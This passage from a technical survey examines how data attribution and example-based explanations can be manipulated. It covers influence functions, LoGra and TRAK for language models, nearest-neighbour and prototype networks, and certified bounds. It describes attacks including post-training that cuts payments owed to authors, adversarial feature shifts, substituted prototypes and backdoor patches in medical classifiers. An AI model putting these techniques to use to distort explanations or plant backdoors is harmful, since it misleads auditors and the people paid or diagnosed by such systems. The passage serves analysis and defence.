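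The claim that the company extracts "relatively more value" from the authors is based on comparing their works with the free ones. But a company's customers care about how good the model is, and it became worse at predicting the authors' works. The attack's formal goal allows the value to fall by a small amount ε, but the researchers never say how much is acceptable. The version with weak unlearning supports the claim better, since it cut TRAK payments by 35.8% and accuracy by ten points. The experiment shows that a company can pay less while its model still produces recognisable imitations, but not that the company keeps everything the books contributed.

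### Whether the lower payments are wrong

The payments before and after the attack are for different texts, because each model wrote its own continuations. Scoring one fixed set of texts with both models would show how much of the drop in payments comes from the changed gradients.

The more important missing test is retraining. If a contract pays authors for the difference their books make, the correct payment depends on what the model would have written without each book. Measuring this requires repeating both the original training and the fine-tuning without that book. Extra training on the authors' works probably makes the model depend on them more, so a lower payment looks wrong, but nobody has measured this.

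The scores could also be correct measurements of something that has little bearing on what the company owes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, interprets the scores as how a trained model would respond to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining. On this reading, a high score may be correct for a passage that the model has just forgotten, because extra weight on it would change the model a lot, while extra weight on a memorised passage would change it very little.

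The test would be feasible at this scale. Leaving out each of the 20 books with ten random seeds would take 200 training runs for each version of the attack. For one of their accuracy tests, Choe and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a larger model, 500 times. Removing whole books would also be more informative than removing single examples. The training examples come from a sliding window, so neighbouring ones may share most of their text, and deleting one could change almost nothing.

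The gradient check that exposes a manipulated logistic regression wouldn't help much here, because a model that a developer honestly fine-tuned on part of its data would probably fail it too.

### How LoGra works and why it moved less

For one layer of a language model, the gradient of a text is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes the product of the layer's inputs uₜ and the error signals sₜ at its outputs. LoGra shrinks both with small matrices before multiplying them:

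Σₜ (P_in uₜ)(P_out sₜ)ᵀ.

The result is a projection of the full gradient. For a model with eight billion parameters, Choe and colleagues calculate that the projection matrices take about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for an ordinary projection. The software stores the projected gradients on disk and reuses them for every new query. In a test on a billion tokens, this made comparisons up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC. LoGra rescales the projected gradients by the inverse of their damped covariance, which it uses in place of the Hessian.

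TRAK also rescales by an inverse covariance, but with a difference that may explain why its payments moved more. For a single model, Park and colleagues define the score of training example i as

(1 − pᵢ) φₜᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ.

Here φ is the projected gradient of f, and Φ stacks these vectors for all training examples. The factor 1 − pᵢ multiplies the score but does not appear in the matrix. LoGra uses the gradient of the loss, which already contains 1 − p, so the factor appears in both the score and the matrix.

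Suppose unlearning makes the loss gradients of the free works five times larger by raising 1 − p. In a direction where nearly all of the gradient comes from free works, the covariance grows 25-fold. Without damping, a free work's LoGra score in that direction falls to a fifth of its former size (5/25), while its TRAK score grows fivefold. In a direction that free works share with the authors' works, the matrix affects both groups equally, so the free works gain relative to the authors' works under either method. LoGra would therefore offset part of the attack, and damping would weaken the offset.

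This explanation follows from the formulas, but Keating and colleagues did not test it. The two methods also project gradients differently, so the result is weak evidence that LoGra is safer in general.

### Removing the effect of gradient size

Large gradients can dominate rankings in language models even without an attack. In their tests on large models, Choe and colleagues limited this with a version of RelatIF that divides each score by the square root of the example's self-influence:

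gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ).

If gᵢ becomes five times longer, the top and bottom of this fraction both grow fivefold, so the score stays the same. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, makes a similar correction. It compares gradients by their cosine so that long answers don't dominate, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026).

Such a correction is an obvious defence, but Keating and colleagues do not report testing it. It removes only the effect of the gradients' size, and post-training can also change their directions.

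Scaling all gradients to the same length can also give suppliers a new way to inflate their scores. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled gradients this way and looked at the ten sentences with the most influence on each factual answer. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A supplier paid by such scores could split its data into many short fragments full of names.

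### How accurate the scores are for larger models

To judge whether an attack has made a score wrong, we need to know how accurate the score was before, and there is less evidence of this for larger models. Choe and colleagues checked LoGra against retraining on models up to GPT-2, where it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. For models with billions of parameters, they checked only whether the top-ranked texts resembled the output. Many did, but when Pythia-1.4B answered a question about household robots, the top-ranked text was a news report about a criminal sentencing.

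The retraining tests also ran LoGra with 16,384 dimensions per layer, while the large-scale runs used only 4,096. *LoRIF* found on GPT-2 that LoGra becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions falls, so the published results may overstate its accuracy on the large models.

Later work scaled up the calculation of influence scores faster than the checks on their accuracy. *LoRIF* computed scores for a model with 70 billion parameters. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compressed gradients to one bit per coordinate. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra with a sixteenth of the storage. Retraining models of 1 to 32 billion parameters required too much computation, so they measured agreement with EK-FAC's rankings instead. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more with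 EK-FAC also tended to predict retraining better, with a correlation of 0.95 for agreement near the top of the ranking and 0.84 for the whole ranking. But measuring agreement with EK-FAC can't reveal EK-FAC's own errors, which might be larger in larger models.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions, then retrained it with random sets of 1% of the data left out. Existing methods predicted the changes in test loss no better than guessing. Their own method, which differentiates through every step of training, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual changes.

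The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. They asked how one particular model would have changed, while the older methods estimate an average over many runs. Still, the result shows that an influence function can accurately predict the effect of retraining a language model if it is calculated exactly. Such a method could take the company's post-training into account, but the independent party would need a complete record of that post-training. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that the method doesn't scale well to many queries, and a payment system would need to score a very large number of outputs.

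Even an accurate influence score might not direct payment to the people a contract is meant to pay. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts that their models had learned, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that a simple text search was better at finding passages that state a fact, while influence scores were better at finding passages that affect the model's answer. These two kinds of passage overlapped more as models and training sets grew. An author who first reported a fact could therefore earn less than one who often mentions the same names.

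### What the small model leaves unknown

Keating and colleagues plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. NanoGPT was trained on its 20 books 41 times over, which makes memorisation easy. A large model is usually trained on far more text, with much less repetition, so fine-tuning might shrink the authors' gradients by more or less than in NanoGPT.

Unlearning could also do a different amount of damage to a real company's model. In the experiment, the free works were a quarter of the books. For a real company, free text might be most of the training data, and forgetting all of it would damage the whole product. The company could avoid most of this damage by unlearning only a small collection of worthless free text with very large gradients, as long as the unlearning did not spread to text that it needed. Because there are only 1,000 paid places per position, such a collection might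 be enough to fill many of them.

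## Prototype and nearest-neighbour explanations

Influence functions are fragile partly because they divide by small eigenvalues of the Hessian. Nearest-neighbour explanations and prototype networks also explain predictions by example, but don't need the Hessian. Nearest-neighbour explanations retrieve the training examples whose internal features are closest to those of the test input. Prototype networks classify an input by comparing it with learned examples, and present those examples as the explanation. Attackers can still manipulate both methods, because a small change to an image can change its features substantially.

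### Retrieving the nearest training examples

A network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, usually taken from the last hidden layer. A nearest-neighbour explanation computes the distance ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖ for every training example xᵢ and shows the closest ones. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds neighbours in every layer and also uses their labels to make the prediction.

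A nearest-neighbour explanation supports a weaker conclusion than an influence score does. It would retrieve a similar image even if the network had never trained on it, so a close neighbour may have had no effect on the prediction.

Suppose a network distinguishes birds from cats using two features. It adds the first feature to a tenth of the second, subtracts 2, and predicts a bird if the result is positive. A test image has the features (3, 2.05), and an attacker changes its pixels slightly so that the second feature falls to 1.95.

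| Training image | Features | Distance from original | Distance from altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (3, 3) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Gull | (4, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cat | (0, 2) | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The nearest neighbour changes from the robin to the gull, while the predicted probability of a bird stays at 77%.

If the features move by some amount, the distance to any training image changes by at most that amount. The neighbours swapped because they were already almost equally close, so the swap is fairly harmless. To make an unrelated image a neighbour, an attacker has to move the features much further without visibly changing the pixels.

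The attacker can use the gradient-sign attack for this. Let uᵢ be the unit vector from training example i to the test input in feature space, and let J hold the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. To first order, the best single step for promoting example j over example i is

δ = ε sign(Jᵀ(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

How far this moves the features depends on J, and so on the network.

### How far an attacker can move the features

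Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a small change to an image's pixels can be enough to make its features similar to those of an unrelated image. They took a source image and a guide image from another class, then searched for a version of the source whose features matched the guide's, changing no pixel by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They tested 100 pairs on each of six networks. In 71 to 91% of pairs, the altered image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. Its features also looked typical of natural images, so a check for unusual features would probably miss it.

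However, the predicted label nearly always changed too, usually to the guide's class, so the neighbours still matched the label even though neither the neighbours nor the label matched the picture. An attacker could probably replace the neighbours and keep the label by using a guide from the source's own class, but the guides in these tests came from other classes. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019) applies a similar idea to image search, using a picture of a flower to retrieve pictures of a tower.

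Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked deep k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts from the training examples nearest to the input in every layer of a network. To get a usable gradient, they replaced the hard cutoff after the k nearest examples with a smooth one. Changing each MNIST pixel by up to a fifth of its range cut accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%.

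A change of that size is easy to see. Their more informative result is that the neighbours were easier to change when the classifier compared learned network features rather than raw pixels. When they limited the overall size of the change instead, fooling the raw-pixel classifier took an average change of length 6.6, and 10% of its predictions still survived. The feature-based classifier failed on every image after an average change of 2.2.

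### Classifying by learned parts

*This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, which uses its prototypes to compute its predictions. The paper points out that prototypes chosen after training play no part in a model's computation, so they may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The network divides an image into a grid and computes a feature vector z for each patch. It compares every patch with every prototype p using the score

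s(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + η)),

where η is a tiny constant. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the image, and a final linear layer turns these scores into a prediction. Near the end of training, the developer replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class. The network can then display that patch beside the part of the test image that matched it.

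Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a prototype can match an absurd part of an image. They trained ProtoPNets on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They altered test images by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel to lower a prototype's score where it originally matched and raise it somewhere else. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original test image, but after the alteration it matched the stomach even more strongly. The altered images kept their correct labels.

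This is partly because ProtoPNet's final layer receives each prototype's highest score but not where in the image that score occurred. If the stomach now scores as high as the head did, the layer receives the same number as before.

On 200 test images, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time with a ResNet-18 network and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. But Hoffmann and colleagues counted a success if any one of the five best-matching prototypes moved to a different place, so the rest of the explanation may have stayed sensible. Training on adversarially altered images reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

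Their second experiment had no attacker. They trained new networks on data in which the images of half the species were compressed as low-quality JPEGs. The prototypes matched those species' test images much less strongly when the images were uncompressed. On the full test set, ResNet-18's accuracy was 80% with the same compression as in training and 45% without it. The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression, while its explanations still pointed to parts of birds. A data supplier could plant such a cue on purpose. Compressing random images from every species during training made the match scores steadier but did not fully solve the problem.

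### Pixels outside the displayed box

ProtoPNet draws a box around the matching part of the image, but the features inside the box also depend on pixels outside it. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) attacked four prototype networks by changing only the pixels outside the box. The table shows how much the match changed for the strongest prototype in each CUB test image, first with ordinary training and then with a modified training method.

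| Network | Box overlap lost | Match strength lost | Accuracy before and after attack | Box overlap lost, modified training | Match strength lost, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24% | 24% | 76%, 68% | 9% | 2% |
| TesNet | 16% | 3% | 82%, 76% | 9% | 0.1% |
| ProtoPool | 32% | 11% | 81%, 76% | 30% | 8% |
| ProtoTree | 28% | 7% | 83%, 70% | 21% | 2% |

The modified training hides random parts of the images. For all the networks except TesNet, it also adds a penalty if hiding everything outside the box changes the match. With this training, some of the weakness can be removed without changing ProtoPNet's ordinary accuracy.

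Sacha and colleagues suggest that TesNet resists the attack mainly because it uses a different similarity score. ProtoPNet's formula divides by the distance between the patch and the prototype, so when that distance is small, a slight change in the features can noticeably change the score. For example, if the distance grows from 0.02 to 0.04, the score falls from 3.9 to 3.3.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes an image classifier that processes parts separately. When the researchers replaced one part with the same part from another class, the contribution of every other part changed by at most 0.044. This result bounds the leakage between parts for the natural images tested, but it doesn't show what carefully chosen noise inside a part could do.

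### Recognising birds with car prototypes

An attacker with access to the model can replace the prototypes themselves. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, did this to ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer. They trained it to recognise the bird species in CUB, then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a different set of photographs and fine-tuned the model. The table shows average test accuracy on birds over five runs.

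| Transformer | Original prototypes | Bird species not in CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

One of the manipulated models identified a Least Auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matched a car's headlight.

The high accuracy is easier to understand if we think of prototypes as landmarks. On a flat map, your distances to any three landmarks that aren't in a line determine where you are, whatever the landmarks are. Similarly, an image's similarities to 2,000 car patches can carry enough information about its features for the final layer to recognise the bird. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningful reasons for the classification.

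Users would probably notice car headlights in an explanation of a bird. Prototypes from other bird species would be harder to spot, and they lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by less than two percentage points.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network that never replaces its prototypes with training patches and so isn't affected by this substitution. They fine-tuned classifiers for skin lesions and bone X-rays on extra copies of the training images, each with a small patch in one corner and the opposite label. In the "disguising" version, another term in the loss kept the features of each patched image close to those of the original, so that the explanation would change little when the prediction flipped. The "red herring" version dropped that term, which let the explanation shift towards evidence for the false prediction.

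The patch flipped 75 to 91% of predictions in the disguising version and 78 to 97% in the red herring version, depending on the network and task. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by zero to six points. For the explanations, the researchers report only an average measure of change and selected examples, including some in which the explanation highlighted the patch, so it is unknown how often a doctor would notice the attack.

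An auditor who looked through all the prototypes would not find the backdoor if the images used to display them contain no patches. Scoring every training image with an attribution method might reveal it, if the auditor has the full training set, but such methods did not always find the planted images in K and Søgaard's test.

### Guarantees that apply only to features

Some recent papers respond by trying to make prototype explanations more rigorous. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) looks for conditions on an image's features such that every input meeting them gets the same label. This guarantee prevents an explanation from leaving out something the prediction needed. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to newer prototype networks. But the conditions apply to the network's features, which may not match what a person sees. Hoffmann and colleagues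 showed that an image region showing a stomach can have the features of a head.

Limiting how fast the features can change with the input would address that weakness more directly. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies such a limit to prototype classifiers.

Outside image classification, *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tested a prototype-based model on phishing websites, using an attack designed to change the explanation without changing the label. The model's explanations changed less than those of LIME, a feature-importance method. The comparison doesn't show whether they would also change less than explanations from influence functions.

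### What the inverse Hessian adds

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared similarity measures with and without the inverse Hessian on image, text and tabular data. The researchers checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same class as the prediction. In a harder test, they merged the classes at random into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test input.

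| Measure | Inverse Hessian | Corrects for gradient length | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yes | No | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | Yes | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient dot product | No | No | 70% | 40% |
| Gradient cosine | No | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |
| Distance between last-layer features | No | Not applicable | 88% | 63% |

Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training examples with very long gradients dominated the rankings of both influence functions and the gradient dot product. Dropping the inverse Hessian improved the results, and so did correcting for gradient length. The inverse Hessian therefore makes this problem worse but isn't its only cause.

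These tests measure whether explanations look plausible, not whether they are accurate or hard to attack. Gradient cosine can pass the same-class test automatically. In two-class logistic regression with non-negative features, an example from the other class can never score above zero. Koh and Liang saw this effect on MNIST when they left out H⁻¹.

All these methods are sensitive to small changes in the input, because they depend on features or gradients that an attacker can alter. A dishonest trainer can also manipulate both influence scores and prototypes while keeping accuracy high. The inverse Hessian alone causes the extra sensitivity in nearly flat directions of the training loss and makes the ranking depend on damping.

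However, the inverse Hessian also protects against one attack that works on nearest neighbours. In the bird example, suppose the trainer doubles the second feature for every image and halves its weight in the final layer. Every prediction stays the same, but the robin's distance from the original test image grows from 0.95 to 1.90 while the gull's stays at 1.00, so the gull becomes the nearest neighbour. Undamped influence scores would not change, just as they don't when a trainer rescales the layers of a ReLU network.

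No published experiment appears to have attacked both influence functions and feature-space neighbours on the same model with the same limit on pixel changes, so it is unclear which is more robust in practice.

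## Provable bounds on how far a ranking can move

When an attack on a ranking fails, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change of a given kind and size can alter the result. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate an interval for each attribution score that should contain the score for every training distribution within a set distance of the actual one. If two training examples' intervals don't overlap, no change within that distance can reverse their order. They certify 68.7% of ranking pairs for an image classifier, to their knowledge the first certified for a neural network. But the proof assumes that the test input, the network's features and the scored example stay fixed, so it doesn't cover most of the attacks described so far.

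### The distance between two training sets

The certificate measures changes in data by the Wasserstein distance. If each of n training examples is a pile of earth with weight 1/n, the distance between two datasets is the least work needed to turn one arrangement of piles into the other, where work is weight times distance moved. With 1,000 examples, moving one of them by 5 units takes 5/1,000 = 0.005 of work, the same as moving every example by 0.005 units. A radius ε therefore allows a few large changes or many small ones.

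### The interval for convex models

For convex models, Li and colleagues start from the ordinary influence score I = −gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ and shift a little of the data's weight to some example z. The parameters then move in the direction −w, where w = H⁻¹g_z, by the same reasoning that gave the influence formula. With u = H⁻¹gₜ and v = H⁻¹gᵢ, they find that the score changes at the rate

S(z) = uᵀ(H_z − H)v + wᵀHₜv + uᵀHᵢw.

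H_z, Hₜ and Hᵢ are the second-derivative matrices of the loss on the single examples z, zₜ and zᵢ. The first term comes from the curvature that z adds to the Hessian, and the other two arise because the gradients gₜ and gᵢ change as the parameters move. This function S is called the sensitivity kernel. If L is the fastest rate at which S changes as z moves, a data change of size ε shifts the score by at most about εL, so the interval is

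I ± εL.

Li and colleagues say that earlier work left out the last two terms, and that including them reduces the error to order ε². But their kernel also leaves out a term, the change in the Hessian of the unmodified examples when the parameters move. This term is zero for squared error, but not for logistic regression.

In a spam filter with a single word, where a third of the training emails are spam, the filter's spam probability p is 1/3. The influence of a spam training email on a spam test email is −(1 − p)/p = −2. Shifting weight to another spam email changes this score at a rate of 6, but the published kernel gives 4. For a non-spam email, the true rate is −3 and the kernel gives −2. The interval would need to be 1.5 times as wide to be valid.

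The published algorithm can also underestimate L, because it compares S only between existing training examples, while an attacker can create new ones. The experiments don't test the convex version.

### Why ordinary distance certifies nothing

For neural networks, Li and colleagues use a simplified TRAK score,

φₜᵀ Q⁻¹ φᵢ, with Q = (1/n) Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ + γ Id.

Here φ is an example's gradient, Q is the damped covariance of these gradients, and γ is 0.0001. Park and colleagues' full method also multiplies by 1 − pᵢ and averages over several models, so the certificate doesn't apply to it directly.

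The network was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The model being explained is therefore a linear classifier on frozen features, as in most of the earlier experiments.

The condition number of Q, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, was 2.71 × 10⁵. Like an inverse Hessian, Q⁻¹ magnifies changes in directions where Q has small eigenvalues, by up to 10,000 times according to the paper. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance between features, the sensitivity constant L was 7.71 × 10⁷. The intervals were so wide that they all overlapped, and the method certified 0% of pairs.

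Part of this problem comes from the damping constant. The appendix defines φ as the gradient of the loss, and for a ten-class classifier of this kind the gradients for the ten classes always add up to zero. At least 513 directions therefore have no variance, and the smallest eigenvalue of Q is γ. The 10,000-fold amplification is 1/γ, so halving γ would double the condition number even if the network and data stayed the same. No real change in the data could move the features along those 513 directions, so a bound that allows for such movement is needlessly pessimistic.

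### A distance rescaled by the covariance

Li and colleagues replace ordinary distance with

d(z, z′) = √((φ − φ′)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ − φ′)),

where φ and φ′ are the features of z and z′. This is the same as rescaling the features to ψ = Q^(−1/2) φ and then measuring ordinary distance. After rescaling, all directions have about the same variance, except those that damping dominates. The score becomes the dot product ψₜ·ψᵢ, and an example's self-influence is the squared length of its rescaled features,

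SI(z) = φᵀQ⁻¹φ = ‖ψ‖².

Shifting weight to an example z changes Q, and therefore the score. Apart from a constant, the rate of change is −(ψₜ·ψ)(ψᵢ·ψ). Moving z changes this rate by at most 2‖ψₜ‖‖ψᵢ‖‖ψ‖ per unit of distance. If R is the greatest length of ψ in the training set, the sensitivity constant is

L = 2 √SI(zₜ) √SI(zᵢ) R.

Examples with high self-influence get wide intervals. According to the abstract, self-influence equals the sensitivity constant, but the proof gives only an upper bound on the constant, which grows with the square root of self-influence.

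In the two-parameter example from the section on curvature, Q = diag(1, 0.01), the test features are (1, 0.05), and the training features are (1, 0) for *a* and (0, 1) for *b*. Suppose no training example has a rescaled length above 10, and let ε = 0.01.

| Training example | Score | Self-influence | L | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 22.4 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| b | 5 | 100 | 223.6 | 2.76 to 7.24 |

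The intervals don't overlap, so the method certifies that *b* ranks above *a*. At ε = 0.02 they would overlap.

On CIFAR-10, the new distance reduced the sensitivity constant 76-fold, to 1.01 × 10⁶, and raised the share of certified pairs from 0% to 68.7%. Li and colleagues expect the reduction to be proportional to the square root of the condition number, but they don't prove it. The square root suggests a factor of about 500 for this experiment, roughly seven times the observed reduction. In a second run with only 5,000 training images, the condition number was similar, at 1.85 × 10⁵, but the reduction was 3,015-fold, about seven times larger than the square root suggests.

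These ratios are hard to interpret because the two constants use different units of distance. The scores are the same under either distance, so they are no steadier under the new one, which only redefines which changes to the data count as small. For example, in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001, a feature change of 0.01 has a length of 1 under the new distance. Comparing 0% with 68.7% is fair only if the two radii allow similar changes to the data, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched them.

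### How much change the certificate allows

Li and colleagues never state the radius behind the 68.7% figure, but their formulas limit how large it can be. The scores of two training examples i and j can differ by at most ‖ψₜ‖(‖ψᵢ‖ + ‖ψⱼ‖), while the half-widths of their intervals add up to 2εR times the same quantity. The intervals can be separate only if

ε < 1/(2R).

A sensitivity constant of 1.01 million implies that R is at least 71, so ε must be below about 0.007. For 50,000 images, this limits total movement to about 350 units. Moving one image's features from one extreme to the other would use 2R, or at least 142 units, so the certificate could cover at most two such changes. If the attacker changed every image equally, each could move by only about 0.007.

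The actual radius was probably much smaller, since at this limit only the most widely separated pairs would still be certified. A small radius in feature space can also exclude image changes that nobody would notice. Sabour and colleagues showed that slight changes to pixels can give an image the features of an unrelated one.

The 68.7% is also weak evidence about the examples a user would see. Pairs that include any of the top 500 images make up only 2% of all pairs, so the total would hardly change even if the certificate failed for every one of them. The highest-ranked examples may well be the hardest to certify, because examples with high scores tend to have high self-influence and therefore wide intervals.

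### What the proof keeps fixed

The proof lets the covariance Q change with the data, but only to first order, and it keeps the features φ fixed. In practice, retraining on new data would change the model's gradients. The kernel for convex models includes this effect in its last two terms. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for omitting those terms, but their own version for neural networks also omits the effect.

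The certificate also assumes that the scored example stays fixed. The interval shows how far the score of *a* can move when other data change, but a supplier who wants more credit would alter *a* itself. Suppose the training set in the two-parameter example has 10,000 examples, and the supplier changes the features of *a* from (1, 0) to (1, 0.9). This moves *a* by a distance of 9, so the training set moves by a Wasserstein distance of 9/10,000 = 0.0009, less than a tenth of the certified radius. The score of *a* still rises from 1 to about 5.5, well outside its interval, and *a* overtakes *b*. This happens because the Wasserstein distance includes only 1/10,000 of the movement of *a*, while the score of *a* depends on all of it. The Shadow and Outlier Attacks alter the supplier's own examples, so the certificate doesn't cover them even when the change is small.

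The bound can also fail under other changes to the data. R is the greatest rescaled length in the existing training set, but an attacker can add an example with longer features, and sensitivity grows in proportion to that length.

The guarantee also doesn't cover altered test images. The small change to the test input described in the section on curvature would still reverse the sign of *b*'s score, even though the certificate had placed *b* safely above *a*.

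The certificate doesn't cover a manipulated model either, because it takes the model as given. After the attack in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, an honest calculator could compute new intervals around the manipulated scores. Those intervals would show how stable the new ranking is, but not that the trainer had chosen the model to produce it.

### Unusual test inputs

A test input unlike the training data can have a very large self-influence, and so a very wide interval. Li and colleagues argue that the wide interval is correct because the model has little data to support an explanation there. But their algorithm caps the test input's self-influence at twice the highest value in the training set. They call the cap conservative, although it makes the interval narrower than the theorem requires. If the true self-influence is four times the cap, the interval is only half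 as wide as it should be.

The algorithm doesn't cap the scores themselves. As a test input becomes more extreme, the gaps between its scores can keep growing while the intervals stay the same width, which makes its ranking easier to certify. The guarantee therefore fails for unusual inputs, where it is most needed. The paper doesn't report how many test images reached the cap, so the cap's effect on the 68.7% is unknown.

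### Finding mislabelled images

Self-influence was more clearly useful for finding wrong labels. Li and colleagues corrupted 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and ranked the images by self-influence. A randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97% of the time. The top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1% of the mislabelled images, along with about 5,300 correctly labelled ones.

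The examples with the least stable scores were often the mislabelled ones, which the paper takes as support for the theory. But Koh and Liang had already used self-influence to find wrong labels without any such theory, and the test doesn't check whether the intervals are valid.

### Guarantees against noisy measurements

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) protect rankings against a different disturbance, errors in the measured performance of models trained on subsets of the data. The Banzhaf value averages an example's contribution over all subsets, weighting each equally. Data Shapley gives equal total weight to each subset size, so a single very small or very large subset counts for much more than a medium-sized one.

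A method's safety margin is the smallest total error that could reverse the order of two clearly different examples, where one contributes at least τ more than the other on average, at every subset size. The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors over all 2ⁿ subsets. The margin is τ for leave-one-out and less than τ(n − 1) for Data Shapley. For the Banzhaf value it is τ2^(n/2 − 1), the largest in the family of methods that includes all three.

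This exponential advantage depends on how one measures the error. If every measurement is off by less than τ/2, all three methods keep the two examples in the same order. The Banzhaf value has an advantage when large errors occur in a few subsets that the other methods weight heavily.

The Banzhaf value was also much more repeatable in practice. Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in training randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The guarantee also covers deliberate tampering with the measured performance, as long as the total error stays within the margin, but it doesn't cover a supplier whose altered data actually changes the models' performance.

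### Guarantees against copies and split accounts

The earlier example of two suppliers showed that splitting a dataset across accounts can raise a supplier's Data Shapley payment. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* proves that no payment rule can prevent this if it always pays each account its exact Shapley value. In that example, the supplier would receive the same payment under the Banzhaf value with or without the split.

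*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) values each example individually and assigns a group the sum of its members' values. Dividing the same examples among more accounts therefore does not change their total value, but a supplier could still add copies.

Treating copies as one unit addresses that problem. In simulations in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, suppliers who submitted exact or near copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest payment with ordinary Data Shapley, and 0.96 times with copies grouped. The guarantee fails if a supplier splits a dataset into parts that share no similar examples, because comparing the data can't reveal that the parts have the same owner. The company would then need other evidence, such as identity checks.

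### Checking the calculator by retraining

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* describes a protocol that would catch someone who halves every attribution score to save money. A verifier asks the person calculating the scores to train models on many random subsets of the training data with specified seeds, then repeats a secret sample of these runs. If the results match, the verifier uses the models to estimate the submitted scores' squared error in predicting the models' outputs, and the lowest error any scores could achieve. The verifier rejects the submitted scores if their error exceeds this minimum by more than a tolerance.

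The number of models the verifier must train doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but it grows as 1/tolerance², so detecting a small change to one supplier's score requires many models. If each example has an even chance of being in a subset, and its presence or absence is coded as +1 or −1, changing one of the best-fitting scores by β raises the squared error by β². Detecting a change a tenth as large therefore requires a tolerance a hundredth as large and 10,000 times as many models.

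### Bounding every model an attacker could produce

A certificate for altered training data would ideally include the effect of retraining. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) provides part of what this would need, with a method that tracks an interval of possible values for every parameter during training. At each step, the method computes the smallest and largest updates an attacker could cause by altering a limited number of examples, and widens the intervals to include both. The final intervals contain every model the attacker could have produced. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer must also limit the size of each example's gradient during training.

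Training usually takes less than twice as long with this method, but the bounds can be very loose because it assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, although no single set of altered examples could produce all of these worst cases at once. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

They did not apply the method to attribution scores. That would require bounding the gradients and the inverse Hessian for every model within the intervals, and the inverse would magnify any looseness in the bounds in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, bound the error of influence functions for convex models, but their analysis doesn't include an attacker. Searches up to December 2026 found no published certificate that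 covers the case where a supplier alters their own examples before a deep network is retrained.

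## What a robustness test has to show

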